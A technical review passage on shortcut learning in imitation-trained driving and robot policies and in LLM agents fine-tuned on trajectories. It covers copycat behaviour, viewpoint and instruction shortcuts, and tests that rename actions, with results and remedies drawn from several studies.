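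Wen and colleagues trained imitation policies on six simulated robots to look for copying. The policies received joint positions but not speeds, so they needed two successive observations to detect motion. The researchers then trained a separate small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In every task, it predicted the imitator's actions more accurately than the expert's. Its error for the imitator was about a third of its error for the expert in HalfCheetah, a running robot, and about a fortieth in Humanoid.

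A policy trained on squared error averages out random variation in the expert's actions, so predictable actions alone do not prove copying. But the policies with the most predictable actions also tended to earn the least reward, and some HalfCheetah robots never started moving. The table shows average rewards, including those for the remedy that Wen and colleagues proposed.

| Task | Latest observation only | Two observations | Two observations with remedy | Expert |
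|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The second observation lowered the reward only in Humanoid, and by less than the variation between training runs. So history usually helped in these tasks, but copying seems to have kept the policies from benefiting fully.

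### Three ways to discourage copying

The remedy in the table removes information about the previous action. An adversary network learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and training adjusts those features to make the prediction harder. However, the previous and next actions are so similar that removing all information about one would remove much of the information about the other. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the next action. Removing information that the two actions share then doesn't make the prediction harder, so training removes only what is specific to the previous action. A further penalty limits the total amount of information in the features.

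This method worked less well with camera images. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that it completed 31.2 out of 100 episodes in dense CARLA traffic, compared with 34.1 for an ordinary policy with a history of frames.

Their own method trains one part of the network to predict only the change from the previous action to the next. In about 69% of the CARLA recordings, this change is close to zero. Predicting "no change" doesn't require information about the previous action, so the network gains little by storing it. A second part combines the features learned this way with the latest frame to choose the action. The method completed 52.0 episodes, while a policy given only the latest frame completed 13.1.

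Chuang and colleagues also tested directly for copying. They took scenes in which the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, then replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one so that the car appeared to be standing still. The ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases, compared with 16.2% for their policy.

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) left the history intact but gave the network a better shortcut. Their system, PrimeNet, first makes a rough prediction of the action from the latest frame alone, then feeds it to the main network along with the full history. Since networks tend to learn simple rules, the main network should build on this prediction rather than infer the previous action.

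They demonstrated this preference by training a network on points from a curve containing an x⁵ term. Between 0 and 1, where all the training points lay, a curve with x⁴ instead looked almost the same. The network's predictions between 1 and 2 followed the true curve when it also received x⁵ as an input, but followed the x⁴ curve when it received x⁴ instead.

In dense CARLA traffic, PrimeNet completed 49.3 of 100 episodes. Timeouts, a typical symptom of a car that stops and doesn't start moving again, fell from 36.1 to 12.0. The method relies on developers knowing which input matters most, and a bad choice can make the policy worse.

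### Compounding error and validation loss

Compounding error is a different problem, in which small mistakes lead a policy into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. It can affect even a policy that uses the right cues. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The copying car, by contrast, may have made no mistake before the light turned green. It stopped correctly, and the recordings contain the same scene, but the car responds to the wrong part of that scene.

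The two problems can occur together. The demonstrations probably never show a car that has sat at a green light for ten seconds. DAgger can help with both problems. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes it as an extension of behaviour cloning that deals with the unfamiliar states a policy reaches. Developers run the policy, ask the expert what to do in those states, and add the answers to the training data. An expert who says "accelerate" for a stationary car at a green light contradicts the copying rule. In the Walker2d task, DAgger earned a reward of 701 with 100 expert queries and 2,170 with 1,000.

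Validation loss, the error on held-out demonstrations, reveals neither problem because the expert produced those demonstrations too. The policy's mistakes cannot build up, since each new frame shows where the expert went. Copying the previous action also remains accurate, since the expert chose that action and it was usually still appropriate.

This loss can rank policies in the wrong order. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared a policy given a history of its positions with one that wasn't. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions. In Hopper, the adversarial remedy raised the test loss from 0.0049 to 0.0087 but nearly quadrupled the reward.

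### A driving benchmark from 2025

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, objected that researchers often tested remedies on the original recordings, in which a car's past largely determines its future. They built a benchmark that keeps one second of real driving from the Waymo Open Dataset as the car's past and changes its destination. A program searches the map for other places, at the same distance as the original destination, that the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes. The added destinations increased the number of scenarios from 3,888 to 9,096.

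Researchers tested MTR, an imitation-trained planner that uses recent movements and a map to propose six paths. They also combined its features with reinforcement learning that rewarded progress towards the destination and penalised collisions and leaving the road. The planners drove in a simulator, where success meant coming within two metres of the destination.

| Planner | Destinations | Reached | Collided | Left the road | Other failure |
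|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, most likely path | Original | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation, most likely path | Expanded set | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| Imitation, path nearest the destination | Expanded set | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Expanded set | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Both | Original | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Both | Expanded set | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

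The fall from 51.0% to 20.6% is weak evidence of copying, because MTR does not receive the destination as an input. Without it, even a planner with a perfect model of the road could not determine which way to turn. If the expanded set includes all the original destinations, a planner that reached 51% of those and none of the new ones would score 21.8%. Choosing the path nearest the destination makes the test fairer only if one of the six paths leads there.

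With reinforcement learning added, the planner reached more of the new destinations, about 43% by the same calculation. It also nearly eliminated the "other" failures, which Zhou and colleagues describe as being stuck, though some may be cars that drove to the wrong place. But collisions and departures from the road together rose from 24.5% to 49.1% of runs. The combined planner also received the destination as an input, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Comparing it with an imitation planner given the same input would help separate the two effects.

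### Robot policies that use history too little

Newer robot policies may instead depend too little on their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a similar predictability test on three simulated tasks. Policies that output a single predicted action again depended on previous actions more than the expert did. Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of actions, showed a dependence 10 to 100 times weaker than the expert's, though random sampling may explain part of this difference. The researchers trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, the reverse of the 2020 remedy. On average, this tripled the success rate of diffusion policies with long histories.

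A policy that remembers the right information during training can still fail when it acts on its own. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit code, a task that requires remembering how many buttons it has pressed. When they explicitly trained the network to track this number, it did so more accurately on new expert recordings. On the robot's own attempts, however, its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They concluded that the demonstrations covered too few of the histories that a robot can produce. They therefore show the policy only a few key moments, such as each button press, so that attempts with different incidental details look alike.

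In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies, varying the task, the network design and the number of demonstrations, and found long histories less harmful than earlier work had suggested. With a suitable design, the disadvantage of a long history shrank as they added data, whereas more data had made the inertia problem worse in the 2019 driving experiments. They suspect that long-history policies overfit small datasets and then drift into unfamiliar states, which would make the problem one of compounding error. They also note that no one has rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

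## Robot experiments that change the mix of demonstrations

Most remedies for copying in driving policies changed the network or its inputs. Robot-arm researchers have also changed the demonstrations, for instance by filming a task from other viewpoints or moving the objects, and then checked whether the shortcut disappeared. These experiments test the theory fairly directly, because the researchers decide which cues occur together in training and can separate them in the test.

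### How varied robot collections are

Xing and colleagues began by measuring real data. They took 27 collections from Open X-Embodiment that developers often use to train general-purpose robot policies. Pretrained vision networks turned the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, scaled to length one, so that similar images became nearby points u and v. The diversity of a collection is the inverse of the average similarity between its images:

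$$S=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right]}$$

With t = 20, every robot collection scored far below standard photograph collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, which was designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The exponential in the score exaggerates such gaps. If all pairs of images had a squared distance of 1.0, reducing it to 0.8 would cut the score by a factor of about 55. A robot working at a table also needs to recognise far less than web photographs cover, so a low score does not by itself mean the data is inadequate.

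The separation between collections is more worrying. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one collection, and only 3.7% of pairs of collections shared any task (13 of 351, if the count covers the same 27 collections). Most collections had fewer than ten tasks. The collections formed separate clusters in a plot of the image features, and some split into several. A background or camera angle can therefore reveal which collection a recording came from, and so which few tasks are likely. The count may understate the overlap if it treats differently worded instructions as different tasks, since the instructions in different collections were fairly similar.

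Xing and colleagues also instructed three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different collection. They acknowledge that they did not identify which cues policies trained on the full dataset rely on, so the link between the measured separation and this failure is a hypothesis.

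### Tying the viewpoint to the task

To test the hypothesis, they built small datasets with the same structure in the LIBERO simulator. The robot had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the tasks differed in where the bowl started and how the instruction described that place. Half the training data showed one set of starting positions from one range of camera angles, and the other half showed different positions from a different range. In the test, they swapped the camera angles. They had removed a second bowl from the scenes, so a policy could ignore the instruction and still succeed by finding the only bowl.

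Xing and colleagues trained three policies. Diffusion Policy receives images but no instructions, MiniVLA is a small vision-language-action model, and π0 is a larger one that its developers had already trained on big robot datasets. People watched videos of the tests and gave each attempt a shortcut score. An attempt scored 1 if the robot clearly did the task that was paired with the camera angle in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to do the correct task, even unsuccessfully. Xing and colleagues do not report checking whether different people gave the same scores.

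When the two ranges of camera angles were narrow and far apart, the policies relied on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced the shortcut score and eventually produced some successes. Adding starting positions to each half also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not Diffusion Policy. The shortcut score fell before the success rate rose, so the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they could do the right one from the new angle. π0 followed the same pattern despite its pretraining.

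The experiment shows that separation and low diversity can cause a shortcut, but not how often they do, because Xing and colleagues searched for the range of camera angles in which each policy's behaviour changed. They also used different settings for different policies, so the results don't show which policy is most prone to shortcuts.

In one case, adding viewpoints made shortcut learning worse. MiniVLA had some success after training with two viewpoints, each shared by several tasks. When each of the ten tasks had its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success rate on the same tests fell to zero. If two viewpoints cover five tasks each, the viewpoint provides 1 bit of information about the task. With ten viewpoints, it provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is enough to identify the task. The added viewpoints would have helped only if the researchers had filmed each task from several of them.

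Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with their own policy in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. When they repeated the LIBERO test, the policy had no successes and a shortcut score of 0.73. They trained a separate network to represent a moment in a recording the same way regardless of camera angle, background or image quality. They then trained the policy to predict this representation of the next few moments as well as the action. Its success rate rose to 58%, and its shortcut score fell to 0.05.

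This method also used extra recordings with artificially altered images, but these alone don't explain the improvement. A policy that used the same recordings but predicted an ordinary representation of the future, which still included details such as the viewpoint, never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.65. The data for the LIBERO tasks still tied viewpoint to task in both cases, so whether a policy learns a shortcut depends on the training objective as well as the data. In a real-robot version, where the target's colour was correlated with the viewpoint, the method raised success from 29.7% to 80.2% and reduced shortcut behaviour from 47.2% to zero.

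### A third object as a bridge

Xing and colleagues also tested π0 on a real arm with two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of "place tissue bag into the plate" with the left camera and 20 of "place snack bag into the plate" with the right. Both bags were on the table every time, so only the instruction and the viewpoint showed which one to move. After fine-tuning on these demonstrations, the robot received each instruction with the other camera's view. It succeeded in 20% of attempts and had a shortcut score of 0.6, because it often moved the bag that the demonstrations had paired with that camera.

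The researchers then added demonstrations of a third object, filmed with both cameras. They call this "bridge" data because it gives the two halves of the dataset a task in common. The shortcut score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 75%.

Before the addition, the viewpoint determined the object, so a policy could ignore the instruction and still fit the training data. Afterwards, each viewpoint was paired with two objects, so the policy had to use the instruction. The viewpoint still gave some information about the object, because no demonstration showed the robot moving the snack bag in the left camera's view. A policy that never moved the snack bag in that view would still have fit the data, but π0 usually followed the instruction.

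The researchers ran ten trials in each of the two swapped conditions, so the success rates correspond to 4 and 15 successes in 20 attempts. Chance would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand experiments, though that calculation does not account for variation between training runs. The comparison also lacks a control with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original two tasks, so some of the improvement could come from having more data.

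Bridge data can also be made from existing recordings. Xing and colleagues used an image-generation model to produce each recording as the other camera would have seen it. This raised the success rate to 55% (11 of 20 trials) and lowered the shortcut score to 0.15. Filming a third object led to 15 successes, but the difference is too small to show that it works better. In another experiment, they cut a banana and a watermelon out of the images and pasted each into the other's scenes, which reduced the shortcut but did not eliminate it.

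Variety in one task can also help with others. In *The Moving Eye*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to pick up five kinds of object, using demonstrations from a single fixed camera. With 2,400 episodes, it succeeded in 43% of attempts when the camera moved during the test. They then replaced half the training mix with demonstrations of putting pens in a holder, filmed from many static and moving viewpoints. Success on the original five objects rose to 83%, although every demonstration of those objects still came from the fixed camera. The pen episodes contained about two and a half times as many frames, so the two training sets differed in size.

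### Familiar behaviour in changed tasks

In Xing and colleagues' experiments, the policy followed the viewpoint and neglected the instruction. Chen and colleagues studied two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, after fine-tuning on LIBERO. They found signs of the opposite shortcut, in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement even when the scene requires a different one.

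Chen and colleagues distinguish changes that leave the right action the same, such as rewording the instruction, from counterfactual changes that require a different action, such as swapping two objects' positions. The π0.5 model completed 92% to 99% of the original tasks, depending on the task suite, but only 9% to 47% after objects were swapped. When the instruction asked for a different task, it completed 11% to 53%. Chen and colleagues first had to correct a fault in the benchmark's published code, which gave the policy the old instruction but scored it on the new task.

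To see what the robot did when it failed, they ran π0.5 on 381 changed tasks and classified its behaviour by hand. In 264 attempts (69%), it followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task (200 attempts), sometimes another task from the demonstrations (59), and occasionally a mixture (5). It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27% of attempts, and moved without a coherent plan in only 4%. GR00T-N1.7 followed familiar behaviours in 73% of attempts.

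A second person independently classified 117 of the attempts and agreed with the first on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of them. This makes the measure better supported than Xing and colleagues' shortcut score. But the overall figure of 69% depends on which changes the researchers chose to include. It was 52% in the suite about spatial relations and 88% in the suite of long tasks. Two of the changes were mild enough that a familiar behaviour could still be right, and excluding them raises the overall figure to 87%.

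The wording of an instruction affected which task the robot chose. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once, the robot carried out a different familiar task in 21 of 30 attempts. In nine attempts, the researchers put another object where the requested one normally stood, then moved that object 10 cm. The robot reached for the wrong object every time, but it adjusted its movement to the new position, so it was not replaying fixed movements. Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects a familiar kind of movement, and vision then guides how the robot carries it out.

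The researchers also looked for this choice in π0.5's internal state, which one part of the model computes from the image and the instruction and another part uses to produce movements. In 45 attempts where the robot had carried out the wrong familiar task, they compared this state with the state that each of the ten known instructions would produce in the same scene. In 34 of them, the closest match was the task the robot had performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22.

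A further experiment replaced the model's internal state at every step with one computed from another task's starting image and instruction. The real scene and instruction stayed the same. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. A similar intervention redirected GR00T-N1.7 in 121 of 200 attempts.

This shows that the internal state influences where the arm goes, but the robot never completed the other task. It also stopped completing the original task, which it had completed every time without the replacement. The inserted state included a fixed image of the other task's starting scene, so the robot could not see the results of its movements. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. A narrower test kept the image the same, inserted the state from a different instruction, and examined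 a single prediction. The predicted movement shifted more towards the expert's movement for that instruction than towards the expert's movements for other tasks.

### More demonstrations and different demonstrations

If each instruction goes with one familiar movement in the training data, more examples of the same kind should not help. Chen and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations. The table shows success rates (%) for training on 25% and 100%.

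| Task suite | Original tasks, 25% | Original tasks, 100% | Positions exchanged, 25% | Positions exchanged, 100% | Different task, 25% | Different task, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.2 | 90.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 22.6 | 21.2 |
| Object | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.6 | 23.8 | 20.2 | 16.6 |
| Goal | 90.6 | 93.6 | 36.0 | 40.2 | 16.2 | 19.4 |
| Long | 94.0 | 94.4 | 14.4 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

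Quadrupling the data did little to close the gap between original and changed tasks, which was at least 34 percentage points at every amount tested. The fall from 39.6% to 23.8% in the Object suite is weak evidence that more data did harm, since each figure comes from one training run and results in this suite varied considerably between runs. The number of training steps did not increase with the amount of data, so the sweep does not show what longer training on the full set would do.

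Chen and colleagues then added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement. They mirrored or shifted the objects in a simulated scene, transformed the recorded path in the same way, and had the robot replay it. They kept each successful replay as a new demonstration. The original and its altered version form a counterfactual pair, which a policy cannot fit by memorising one movement per instruction.

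The new demonstrations raised the average success rate after an exchange of positions from 36% to 56%, with the number of training steps and examples per step unchanged. Putting both members of each pair into the same training step raised it to 59%, so most of the improvement came from the new data. This pairing also changed the balance between original and altered examples, so the further gain may not come from the pairing itself.

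The policy improved only on the part of the task that the new data varied. In one test, the researchers named a new destination for the bowl. The ordinary policy still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 attempts, while the policy trained on pairs did so in 3. When they named a different object to pick up, both policies still took the bowl. Every instruction in that suite mentions the same black bowl, and the altered versions kept that wording, so the policy could fit the data without using the object's name.

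In an early attempt to build pairs, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes in the Object suite front to back, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes required different movements, but the most prominent objects stayed in similar parts of the image. Chen and colleagues argue that the policy could not distinguish the mirrored scenes from the originals, so similar images came with conflicting actions. Their explanation is supported by two other results: success stayed at 93% when they mirrored the scenes left to right, and was 97% when they shifted the objects after mirroring front to back.

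Variety therefore helps only if the policy can see it, but visible variety was not enough. In these preliminary runs, no version of the data gave a success rate above 12% after positions were swapped, not even the versions that preserved performance on the original tasks. The rate reached 71% only in the later experiments, which trained on all four suites together and used a different fine-tuning method.

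Some collections already contain counterfactual pairs. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the drawer, switch and other fixtures are in different places in different scenes, so the same instruction requires different movements. Training on matching demonstrations together raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, without new recordings. This comparison used one training run per method, but it suggests that a policy may fail to make full use of the variety already in its data.

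### Two ways to use 400 demonstrations

Chen and colleagues' most practical experiment used a real UR5e arm and a fixed number of demonstrations. The robot had to pick up one of four objects and put it in a box. One model learned from 100 demonstrations per object, all with the objects and box in the same layout. Two others learned from 25 demonstrations per object in each of four layouts, the original and three mirrored versions. One of these two also trained on pairs together.

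| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Reworded instruction | 19/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Unseen positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| Unseen positions and a new can | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two cans exchanged | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

In the last test, the exchanged cans matched one of the mirrored layouts. The researchers trained separate four-layout models without that layout so that the arrangement was new to every model.

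The difference between 3 and 30 successes in 40 is too large to be due to chance. Repetition helped very little. A second single-layout model, trained on a quarter of the demonstrations, succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts across the two tests with unseen positions, while the full single-layout model succeeded in 3. The advantage of paired training is less certain, because the difference between 30 and 35 successes could easily be due to chance, and the experiment had only one model of each kind.

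The single-layout model had never reached for the unseen positions, so it may have failed there because it lacked the skill rather than because it had learned a shortcut. Swapping the two cans is a better test, because both cans stood in places that the robot had practised reaching and it only had to notice which can was where. It still failed in 16 of 20 attempts, as one would expect if it had learned to associate each instruction with a place.

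The experiment covered one type of task with four objects on one table. The original layout was also an extreme case, because the objects were always in the same positions. New layouts would probably help less if the operators had moved the objects between recordings.

### Which kinds of variety help

The largest of these experiments on variety tested policies in new places and with new objects. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. Most of the work concerned two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They trained separate policies on different numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations. To test policies trained on varied objects in one environment, they used eight new objects in that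 environment. They tested the others in eight new environments.

Testers gave points for each stage of a task, and the researchers converted these into a score between 0 and 1. The shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law:

$$1-\text{score}\approx\beta X^{\alpha}$$

Here X is the number of training environments, objects or environment-object pairs, and α is negative, so the shortfall shrinks as X grows. More environments helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

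Adding demonstrations for the same environments and objects soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. The larger datasets received more training steps, so short training alone does not explain the plateau. Following this pattern, the researchers recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Success rates in new environments with new objects were 87.5% and 90%, respectively.

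The human scoring was more careful here than in the smaller studies. Testers evaluated several policies together, in random order and from identical starting positions, which limited the effect of their expectations. However, each power law is based on only six data points, and the prediction that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would require 1,191 environment-object pairs extrapolates far beyond the 32 pairs in the data. Each policy also learned a single task and received no instruction, so the experiments tested success in new surroundings but not whether a policy would follow the wrong cue when asked to do something else.

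Each environment in the 32-pair dataset had its own object, so the surroundings revealed which object was present, but not where on the table it stood, because the operators varied its position. In Xing and colleagues' simulations, where giving each task its own viewpoint caused a shortcut, the viewpoint revealed where the bowl started, and so what the robot should do. A correlation between two features of the scene is therefore much less dangerous if neither predicts the movement that the robot has to make.

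Demonstrations that vary in one respect may also leave a shortcut in another. Tang and colleagues trained a robot to put pens in a holder using many camera positions but only one holder position. The robot succeeded in 95.0% of attempts with the holder in its usual place and 71.9% when they moved the holder by its own width. A policy trained on a mixture of static and moving camera views scored 91.9% and 90.6% in the same two tests. The researchers credit the mixture of views, but that dataset also varied the holder's position, which is a simpler explanation for the improvement.

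More variation sometimes lowered success. In tests with a moving camera, one policy succeeded 54.8% of the time when trained only on demonstrations filmed with a moving camera, and 80.5% when trained on demonstrations filmed from many static positions. Tang and colleagues suggest that constant changes in the image made the task harder to learn. The policy did best, at 89.0%, with a 1:3 mix of moving to static views. The other three policies they tested also did best with a mixture, but the best ratio ranged from 1:1 to 1:11.

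## Testing trained agents with changed instructions and interfaces

In the robot arm experiments, researchers built a shortcut into the training data and then tested whether the agents had learned it. Most agents' training data was not designed for such a test, so researchers instead alter one detail of a familiar task and check whether the agent responds as it should. Renaming a button should not affect whether the agent can press it, but a request for a different product should lead to a different purchase. Some changes make a task harder for any agent, so the fairest comparison is to give the same altered test to the model as it was before training on demonstrations.

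### Renaming the actions

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, ran such tests in 16 environments from the AgentBench and AgentGym benchmarks. The environments include an online shop (WebShop), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld). Each one gives the agent a list of named actions with descriptions. Their method, PIPE, changes the names but keeps the descriptions, the tasks and the effects of the actions the same. One version uses synonyms, so that "click" becomes "press", and another uses meaningless names such as "z1". An agent that uses an old name gets an error message.

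The largest drops came in AgentBench's WebShop, which has only two actions, searching and clicking. AgentLM-14B, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on trajectories from the same benchmark, scored 61.2 out of 100 with the original action names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless names. GPT-3.5, which Gu and colleagues count as untrained, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5 in the same three conditions.

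These two models differ in much more than fine-tuning. For a cleaner comparison, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on AgentGym trajectories and tested each before and after. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores in five environments.

| Environment | Before: original names | Before: synonyms | Before: meaningless | After: original names | After: synonyms | After: meaningless |
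|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| TextCraft | 70.0 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 74.0 |
| Maze | 80.0 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 24.0 |

In ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised scores by 5 points with the original names but lowered them by 10.5 and 14.5 points with the new ones. With 200 tasks, the gain could easily be due to chance, but the drops are less likely to be.

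More often, the trained agents lost part of their advantage but still outperformed models without fine-tuning. In SciWorld, fine-tuning added 26 points with the original names, 12 with synonyms and 9 with meaningless names. In AgentGym's WebShop, nearly all of a very large gain remained, so trajectory fine-tuning does not always lead to a collapse like AgentLM's. TextCraft, a crafting game with three actions, showed no clear effect. In the maze, fine-tuning seriously hurt performance for reasons unrelated to names, so a renaming test alone would have missed the damage.

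The error logs include cases of agents still using the old action names. One agent tried to click, was told to use "press" instead, and tried to click again. In SciWorld, the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B used old names about 13 times per task after the change to synonyms, compared with 0.15 times before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B used them less than once per task in ALFWorld, so either those calls were concentrated in the tasks it failed or something else went wrong too.

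Agents can have some of these habits before fine-tuning. In an environment for database queries, PIPE changed the "sql" label that marks a block of code. Gemma3-4B used the old label 6.9 times per task before fine-tuning on any of the trajectories, presumably because the label is common in ordinary text about programming.

### Measuring the preference for old names

A score can fall for several reasons, so Gu and colleagues also measured the habit directly. They gave the agent both the original names and the synonyms, told it that they were equivalent, and counted how often it used each. They ran every test twice, with a different set of names listed first. Their measure, Interface Reliance (IR), is

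$$\mathrm{IR}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n^{(k)}_{\text{ori}}+\alpha}{n^{(k)}_{\text{syn}}+\alpha}\right)$$

K is the number of tasks, and the two n's are the number of times the agent used original names and synonyms in task k. The constant α, set to 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no preference, and an IR of 3 means the agent used the original names roughly three times as often as the synonyms.

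The formula is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme tasks. Suppose an agent uses the original name 20 times in one task and the synonym once in another. The two ratios are 21 and 0.5, which have an ordinary average of 10.75 and a geometric mean of about 3.2. The geometric mean is still well above 1 even though the agent chose each name in one task, so long tasks still count for more.

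In SciWorld, fine-tuning raised IR from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B. In the word game Wordle, IR stayed close to 1 for every model. The IR before fine-tuning matters because models can already prefer some words. Gemma3-12B, for example, started with an IR of 0.22 in SciWorld, a strong preference for the synonyms.

An agent with a low IR may still depend on the old names. AgentLM-70B had an IR of 0.93 in AgentBench's WebShop, but its score fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when synonyms replaced the old names and to 0 when meaningless names did. An agent may use either name when both work and still fail when only the new one works.

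Gu and colleagues also tracked Qwen3-8B over eight passes of training on a set of trajectories. On database tasks, early training raised the score with the original names, lowered it with new names and increased IR. Later, the scores with new names recovered and IR fell slightly. On Linux terminal tasks, scores recovered less, and mainly with meaningless names. In a separate run on SciWorld, the gap between scores with original and new names never closed. Developers who decide when to stop training using only the score with the original names could therefore pick the model when it is most brittle.

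Their explanation is that agents memorise names when they have to learn many actions from limited data. SciWorld has 26 action names and ALFWorld has 13, while TextCraft has 3. But the number of actions can't be the whole explanation, because WebShop has only 2 actions and produced the worst collapse, and a weather environment with 19 had IR values near 1 for three of the four trained models.

The first version of *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, from February 2026, concluded that trajectory fine-tuning "inherently induces" interface shortcuts. The ICML conference version, from later that year, makes a weaker claim that fits the results better: trajectory fine-tuning can amplify reliance on familiar names, with sharp drops in several environments.

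### Renaming is not always harmless

Some models without this fine-tuning also scored much lower when actions were renamed. GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 in AgentBench's WebShop with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with meaningless names. In AgentGym's version of the shop, even synonyms cut its score from 21.9 to 6.7. The model was not fine-tuned on these benchmarks' trajectories, but OpenAI may have trained it on other records of tool use. A meaningless name like "z2" may also be harder to use than "click".

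A change that preserves the meaning of a task can make it much harder. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on tasks where the agent had to find a record. Replacing one lookup with a chain of three lowered its success rate by 86.1 percentage points, while moving a rule from the general instructions to the relevant tool's description had no effect. Three lookups give the agent more chances to go wrong, so the drop is not evidence of a shortcut. This is why the scores from before fine-tuning matter in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

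Training on varied interfaces helps, but mostly with the kinds of variation in the training data. In a supervised fine-tuning experiment, *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* reports gains of 14.6 points on the changes used in training, 8.8 on new combinations of them and 11.2 on stronger versions. The score fell by 2.4 points on an entirely new type of change. After reinforcement learning on a mixture of seven variants, the average gain across four established benchmarks was 3.0 points on trained variants and 0.3 on others.

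*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) removes tool names as a useful cue. It pairs each training interface with an altered copy in which only descriptions and input formats identify the right tool, so an agent that has memorised names cannot fit both. This training made an agent fine-tuned on trajectories robust to renamed actions, and it worked better on unfamiliar interface changes than ordinary training on several interfaces.

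The type of training may also matter. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) changed tool names, parameters and instructions, and found that agents relied more on familiar symbols the longer they were trained with supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy was more stable in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### Robot policies without instructions

For robots, the most direct test is to remove the instruction. *LangForce* trained a vision-language-action model on camera images alone and tested it on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions.

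In three of the four LIBERO suites, the policy without instructions had success rates between 86% and 99.6%. The benchmark hardly requires instructions, because the task is nearly always clear from the scene. This does not show that the model with instructions ignored them. In the Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene, the policy without instructions scored 9.8%, about what guessing one task in ten would give. The model with instructions scored 97.4%, so it must have been using them in some way.

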